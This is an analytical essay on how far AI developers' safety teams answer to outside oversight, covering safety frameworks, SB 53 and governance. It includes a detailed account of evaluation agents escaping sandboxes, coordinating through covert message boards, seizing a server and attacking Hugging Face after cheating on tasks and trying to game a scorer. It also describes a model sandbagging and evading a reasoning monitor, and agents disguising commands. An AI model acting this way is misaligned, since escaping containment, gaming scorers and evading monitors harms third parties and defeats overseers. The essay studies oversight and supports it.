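# Whether AI companies' internal safety teams answer to outside and international oversight

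## What does it mean for a safety team to be accountable to outsiders?

A safety team answers to outsiders only indirectly, through its employer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their internal safety teams test these models for danger, design safeguards and advise on release. No international body can compel one of these teams to explain itself, but some state, national and European Union (EU) authorities can require the company to provide documents and incident reports, and some can seek fines.

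This arrangement came under strain in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether the arrangement seems adequate depends on which safety staff are in question and what accountability means.

### Researchers, testers and committees

"Safety team" covers people in three different jobs. Researchers study why models misbehave and develop ways to prevent it. Testers measure what a particular model can do and advise on its release. Committees weigh the evidence and decide, or help to decide, whether to release the model. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The trial version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, separated the three jobs. Research groups such as Superalignment were to suggest safeguards, and a Preparedness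 team was to evaluate models and send regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes two kinds of evaluation. For automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. In slower "deep dives", human experts or outside laboratories check what the automated tests suggest. For biological weapons, testers look at how much a model helps at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

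The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board is above them and can require safeguards or stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief this committee on the safety evaluations for major models. The word "committee" can thus mislead an outsider, because a board committee that never runs a test may be able to stop a launch even when an advisory group of employees cannot.

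A failure of "the safety team" can mean several things. A tester may miss a capability, or may find it but have an executive disregard the finding. An outsider would need different information to detect each failure, and would want a different person to explain it.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, deliberately defined accountability narrowly in his 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He was writing about EU institutions, and complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.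 A relation that lacks any one of these elements does not count as accountability.

The definition excludes much of what companies and governments call accountability. Transparency alone does not qualify, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A developer that publishes a safety document has informed the public, but it has not yet given an account to a body that can question it. Consultation does not qualify either, because experts who comment on a company's draft policy advise it before it acts, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the company has already done.

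Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the threat of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because this distinguishes being held to account from supplying information at no risk. His broad definition of consequences includes fines, vetoes and the damage that bad publicity can do to a reputation or career. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman or auditor, for example, may expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act. Under this definition, critical press coverage and outside evaluations can help hold AI companies to account, but their effect is uncertain because it depends on somebody learning of the failure and the company having reason to care.

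Bovens had public officials in mind, but later authors have applied his definition to AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a 2022 paper on machine learning, adds that people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belong in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. On this view, if OpenAI was to blame for the July attack, Hugging Face has a claim to an explanation, as well as any regulator. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, explicitly includes the standards against which the forum judges the actor, which Bovens's short definition leaves implicit. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites the scholar Olsen, who likewise counts formulating and applying such standards as part of accountability. Without a standard, a forum can express displeasure but has no settled way to establish that the actor failed.

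These accounts together yield four tests for any arrangement that is supposed to hold a safety team or its employer to account:

- What standard applies to the conduct?
- What must the company or the team disclose, and to whom?
- Who judges?
- What follows from failure?

An arrangement that fails one of these tests may still do some good. It does not amount to accountability in the narrow sense.

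### Pledges, contracts, laws and treaties

Bovens allows that accountability can rest on an informal or even self-imposed obligation rather than a legal one, as when an agency volunteers for an audit. A rule is binding only if it creates a legal duty that a court, regulator or treaty body can enforce.

A voluntary pledge creates no legal duty by itself, so a company can usually abandon it with only some embarrassment. A contract binds the parties who sign it, and any of them can ask a court to enforce it, but members of the public who did not sign usually cannot. National law, or state law in a federation such as the United States, binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agreed. EU law can do the same across all the member states at once, as the EU AI Act does for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A treaty binds the countries that join it, and normally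 binds a company only when those countries pass laws to carry it out.

One arrangement can combine several of these. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House, and in December they set dates for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also said they would aim to convene an independent board committee by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. These are pledges, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Once hired, an auditor can insist on whatever access its contract with the company grants, but its first duty is to the company that pays it. The government and the public can see only what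 the contract or a separate law entitles them to.

### A dangerous result a week before launch

To see how the four tests work, suppose that a tester at a large Californian developer is evaluating a new model a week before its launch. She finds that, with ordinary hacking tools, the model can break into well-defended networks without human guidance. She writes up the result and recommends delaying the launch. The company has a safety framework much like OpenAI's and falls under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

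The company largely sets the standard itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the tester's finding is clearly relevant. But the law requires the company to describe its own thresholds and safeguards and comply with what it wrote, rather than setting the level of hacking skill at which a company must hold a model back. If the company had set its threshold higher, the same test result might not have triggered any action.

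The law requires the company to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it releases the model. The company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. It does not have to report the tester's finding as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. That term covers events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. It does not cover a worrying result in a planned evaluation. The public and the state might therefore not learn of the finding until launch day, too late to prevent the release.

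If a large developer postpones the launch and uses the model only internally, SB 53 instead requires it to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Everyone who judges the finding before launch works for the company or sits on its board. Under a policy like OpenAI's, the advisory group would consider the tester's report, the chief executive would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. SB 53 does not require any official to approve the release. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives the office no express power to question the company about its published summaries. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case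 for penalties, and a court would then judge whether the company broke the law. Bovens considers questioning the actor as much a part of accountability as the report, but here outsiders question the company late, if at all.

The consequences depend on what the company did. If it ignored its own framework, published nothing or misled the public, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that bears these duties, although several violations could add up. If the company followed its framework, disclosed the result and launched over the tester's objection, it may have broken no part of SB 53. The state could object that the framework was too lax, but it couldn't penalize the company under this law for laxness alone.

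A real release followed a similar path in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model the same day it published the overview. On its face, this did not breach the framework, which requires the company to address such a danger but allows release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Under the April 2025 version, however, OpenAI's own leadership judges whether they do.

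### Why the company answers and the team does not

In the invented case, the law applies only to the developer. The tester has no duty to report to California, and the Attorney General cannot fine her for a poor evaluation. Treating the organisation as a single actor is a common solution to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for what. A forum can also call the person at the top to account and leave that person to deal with subordinates, or try to judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts and regulators often prefer to deal with the organisation because they then don't have to search for the responsible individual.

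OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, assigns the company's legal duties to two corporate entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. The Safety Advisory Group and the heads of two safety departments may propose changes to the policy, but the legal department runs the process for updating it. Safety staff supply much of the substance of what the company tells regulators, but regulators can pursue the corporate entities, not the safety staff.

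There are good reasons to put the duty on the company, which decides whether to release the model, earns the revenue, and can pay for better safeguards. A tester whose advice the chief executive may overrule should not be blamed for the decision. Personal penalties might also make testers less willing to write down an alarming result. Bovens, however, argues that it is fairer to blame individuals according to what they actually did, and he points to medicine, where a disciplinary tribunal can examine a single physician's work. SB 53 creates no such tribunal for people who test AI models. This seems the right choice for testers at present, because they have little power over the outcome. The argument is weaker for the executives and directors who do have that power.

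The corporate approach can hide disagreements inside the company. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third parties, but it does not require the company to publish what its safety staff recommended. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows employees to ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material, but gives the public no equivalent right. An outsider who reads that a company judged a model safe enough to release may have no way to know whether its testers agreed.

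California's SB 53 does recognise safety staff in one capacity, as potential whistleblowers. It bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees", who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, for taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The tester in the example could use this protection if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company was breaking the law. SB 53 would not oblige her to report her concerns to the state.

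## Who decides when a safety team objects to a release?

Executives decide whether to release a model when a safety team objects. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can release a model against the advice of the company's safety advisers. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the officer who runs the safety policy. Directors at both companies can intervene, but testers cannot veto a release. A tester's objection therefore has the most influence when the company has already written down what it will do about a dangerous result.

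### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision-makers receive the evidence in two documents. Testers compile a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of the automated evaluations and anything that affects how to interpret them. For a model that has reached a dangerous level, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could still occur, the protections against each possibility, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

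The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints its members to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Advisers therefore cannot block a launch by never finishing their review, but an unfinished review also does not by itself oblige anyone to wait.

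The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management, and its powers rest partly on commitments to state attorneys general. The framework does not require the committee to approve each launch beforehand, so directors who might want to stop a release must hear about the disagreement in time.

OpenAI follows a different rule for models that it is still training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face attack. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The staff on call can order the pause, whereas in a release decision any remaining doubt goes to the chief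 executive, who may accept the risk.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together judged whether the safeguards were good enough for a release, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer shares in the decision, unlike OpenAI's advisory group, but is still part of management.

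The Trust began with five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and Anthropic set it up so that they would have no financial interest in the company. The plan in 2023 was for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. Choosing directors gives the Trust considerable power, but it is a slow way to influence a launch that is a week away.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that it wanted to fix shortcomings it had found in more than two years of use and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version relies on Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, these go further than the system cards that developers publish alongside new models. In them, Anthropic assesses its overall risk and explains why it is continuing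 to develop and deploy. A finding of high risk does not automatically stop development or deployment, because Anthropic can declare in a report that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk and still decide to proceed itself.

The board and the Trust have more control when Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its model would add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. GovAI reports that both bodies must approve a decision that relies on this "marginal risk" argument. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The clause does not require a separate board vote.

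The argument has some merit, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to launch. Anthropic's rule seems better here because it takes the judgement away from the executives who feel the competition most directly.

Anthropic has since given the Trust more ways to get information. According to the company's list of policy updates, a change in April 2026 lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and requires the company to brief the trustees regularly. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes rules on how reviewers are chosen, when they work and what access they get. The trustees can thus get a second opinion from people whom management did not choose alone, but outside the marginal-risk cases they would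 still have to persuade management or work through the board to change a decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepare a safety case before externally releasing a model that has reached one of the listed levels of dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the plans for dealing with such a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended safety cases to some large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

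Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company was to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level and not to release one that reached "high". The research and product teams reviewed the evidence, joined by reviewers from other disciplines as needed, so the people who built a model could also help approve it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote in August 2025 that it intended to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. An outsider would then know whom to ask about a failure, but not whether the risk owner could have prevented the launch.

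### OpenAI's two frameworks

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two safety frameworks: its own Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. Critics say that the second document drops commitments on halting development, outside testing and internal deployment. The two texts differ on all three points:

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
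|---|---|---|
| Halting development | At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | No equivalent rule; OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
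| Internal deployment | Covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |

The critics are right about the wording, but the promise of outside testing was already weak in 2025 because OpenAI decided when a model needed it. The missing halting rule is the larger change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

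OpenAI says it has dropped nothing, because its older Preparedness Framework still applies. OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The company wants to be free to develop the framework as the science changes, using its own definitions of catastrophic risk and without the legal thresholds for computing power.

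The newer document is also broader in some ways. Its threshold for severe harm is close to SB 53's and far below the older document's. It covers manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI also commits in it to show material changes to the board committee and to publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The split still matters because OpenAI designates only the newer document as its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI kept developing a model that its older Preparedness Framework required it to halt, it would break its own policy, but the state would find it harder to show a breach of the SB 53 framework. The SB 53 framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides, but that appendix does not contain the halting rule.

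Companies can also revise these policies before a rule applies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The April 2025 revision abolished the "low" and "medium" levels and allowed OpenAI to release more dangerous models if they had sufficient safeguards. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. The change is defensible, because a capable model behind strong protections may be safer than a weaker one without them. But it replaces a limit that outsiders could check with the company's judgement of its own safeguards.

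### The halting rule in practice

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, the model it released in September, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company then had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI halted some of the work. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold while others continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

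Whether this kept the promise depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards. The 2025 framework describes protections for the High level in detail but sets no equivalent standard for Critical. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI can fairly say that the new controls were the specification, and that they took time and computing power. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, decided it had met it and resumed its largest run, all within about three weeks.

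The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. Researchers instructed it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such a model doing this. Because the researchers ordered the deception, the result does not show that Astra would deceive anyone unprompted. It still matters for release decisions, because the advisory group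 and the chief executive rely on test results that such a model could distort.

Outsiders can now examine much of this evidence, including findings unfavorable to the company, but not how the people in charge weighed it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the final decision or whether anyone objected.

### Safety teams since Superalignment

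Someone also has to raise the objection, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the safety staff who might do so. It formed the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team later that year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded a third team, which promoted the company's stated mission, and moved its seven employees to other teams.

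Unlike those teams, the Preparedness team was responsible for testing models before release, and whether it still exists is in dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

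The new arrangement may have advantages. Engineers may not read a central team's warnings, and specialists who work beside the people building a model may notice problems sooner. But these specialists may also find it harder to object, because they would be delaying their own colleagues' launch. Under the published framework, their reports still go to the Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders can no longer identify a team responsible for the overall assessment.

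The people in charge have also changed often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness in July 2024 and had given up the role by April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran the team for about five months before moving to research on self-improving AI. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left in July, when OpenAI merged safety into its research organisation.

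This turnover makes it harder to hold anyone to account for a warning that led to no action, since the person who received it may have changed jobs or left before outsiders learn of it. The turnover does not show that OpenAI's decisions became more reckless, as the company slowed Astra in August, after the reorganisation.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much these policies commit companies to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The researchers published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so that others could check them.

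The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which includes who decides and who can challenge the decision, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75% on governance, a wider gap than in any other category. Companies could close much of this gap by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

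Stelling and colleagues also checked whether each company had a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three other companies scored 25%, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders for holding companies accountable.

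The study scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague policy would score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since published new frameworks. The finding about discretionary language is the most reliable, because anyone can confirm it by reading the policies, and it fits OpenAI's 2026 document at least as well as the older one.

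The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. The index is useful for comparing companies, but a letter grade gives little indication of how a company would handle a tester's objection.

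### An auditor inside the company

One proposal that addresses how companies make release decisions is an internal audit function, a team within the company that checks whether its controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Public companies and banks routinely have such teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set one up.

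Audits could cover three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. At the system level, they would check protections such as access controls, monitoring and the security of the model's files. At the governance level, they would examine safety committees, release decisions, and the procedures for escalating concerns and overriding advice. A governance auditor could find out whether OpenAI's advisory group had received the full reports before a launch, whether executives had overruled it and whether the board knew. Directors would no longer have to rely on executives to report on their own decisions.

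Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, while outsiders contribute expertise and some independence. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also have a legal reason to consider this arrangement, because the code requires them to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the checking.

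One difficulty with audits is how quickly companies release models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between one annual audit and the next. Audits of models also require scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer because committees and procedures change more slowly, although OpenAI's recent reorganisations suggest that even these would need frequent updating. More frequent audits would also take time from the safety staff whose work they are meant to support.

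The auditors' independence is harder to secure because they would be on the company's payroll, and a board that deferred to a powerful founder could ignore them. Their reports would go to the board, so regulators and the public would learn of a suppressed objection only if the board chose to tell them or a law required it to.

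## What did the Hugging Face attack show about internal review?

The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's staff could notice signs of danger, have the means to act, and still let the work continue. An internal team saw agents breaking their restrictions more than six weeks before the attack. Two weeks before the attack, on-call responders traced an alarm to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised against stopping the evaluation. No public record shows that either warning reached the board's Safety and Security Committee.

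OpenAI's formal review process offered little protection because it centres on releases. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

### From the first message to the public statement

The agents were copies of OpenAI's models, each working on its own task with software tools. They ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that OpenAI designed to restrict their internet access and, in most cases, keep them apart. They could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and some began leaving messages there for other agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run asked for a missing file.

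| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Who outside learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange notes and reach the internet | An internal team | Nobody on record |
| 27 June | An alarm leads to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call responders | Nobody on record |
| 4–7 July | The server crashes, staff rebuild it, and evaluations resume | Incident responders and their leaders | The server software's supplier, about one flaw |
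| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face, which did not know who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Staff learn of the attack but not of OpenAI's part in it | The public |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates an alarm and finds the connection | Executives and the Safety and Security Committee | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

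By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told. Whoever ran the training could presumably have paused it.

As part of the activity in May, agents used login credentials they found exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, and its accounts of these events do not show that staff knew about the repository at the time. If they did, Hugging Face had an obvious interest in being told.

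OpenAI missed its clearest chance on 27 June. A security tool flagged activity inside the research network, and responders linked the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. They saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

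The responders' reaction is partly understandable, because ExploitGym asks models to hack and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, so signs of hacking would have looked less strange there than elsewhere. But the responders had seen the agents communicating through a channel OpenAI had never meant them to have. OpenAI has also paused work over a less serious incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company disclosed on 20 July that it had paused a different unreleased model after that model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

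Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. They also reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

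OpenAI says the first message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July response, but its responders had identified the board eight days before that response began. So the leaders fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the evaluations without understanding that agents had been pooling their discoveries. They could not have predicted the particular flaws the agents exploited next, some of which nobody had found before, but they knew that agents had just taken over a server.

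Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system found the intrusion in the company's security data, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

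Two days later, another alarm led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own research network. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, emphasised that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI's staff detected the later activity on their own network six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

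KQED read SB 53 as giving California no right to a report, because the attack injured nobody, fell short of catastrophic harm and came out of a safety evaluation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Before 20 July, however, outsiders depended on OpenAI's staff to recognise the danger and choose to tell them.

### What the safety committees knew

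OpenAI has documented what its safety committees did after the attack. It briefed the Safety and Security Committee regularly on its new controls, and the committee oversaw the company's investigation. The Safety Advisory Group helped review the investigation and the remedies.

Their role before the attack is unknown. OpenAI has not disclosed whether either body heard about the agents in May, the alarm in June or the server takeover in July. It also has not disclosed who approved the restart on 7 July. The Preparedness Framework covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the advisory group might have reviewed the prototype, but there is no public evidence that it did.

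Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, has called on OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew. It considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It also credits the committee with using its powers over releases. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at a trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said management had not pushed back.

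That testimony is good evidence that the committee can influence a launch. But launches come to the committee through a planned process, while it learns of an alarm on a Saturday in June only if somebody tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. The committee can therefore hardly discover a problem that management has not recognised or reported.

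### What METR could and could not examine

The main outside investigation produced detailed evidence about the agents but little about the people supervising them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

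The investigators also corrected OpenAI's early explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by cheating. These agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

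This bears directly on internal review because the agents were trying to falsify the kind of results that reach the Safety Advisory Group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

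Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people could not read so much material in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

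OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on its own network. OpenAI's handling of the investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

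These terms gave outsiders a much better view of the agents than OpenAI's word alone would have given them. But the public has only OpenAI's account of why the responders let the evaluation run on 27 June and why their leaders restarted it on 7 July. METR wants more thorough inquiries. According to The Decoder, it thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

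### How Anthropic found its own incidents

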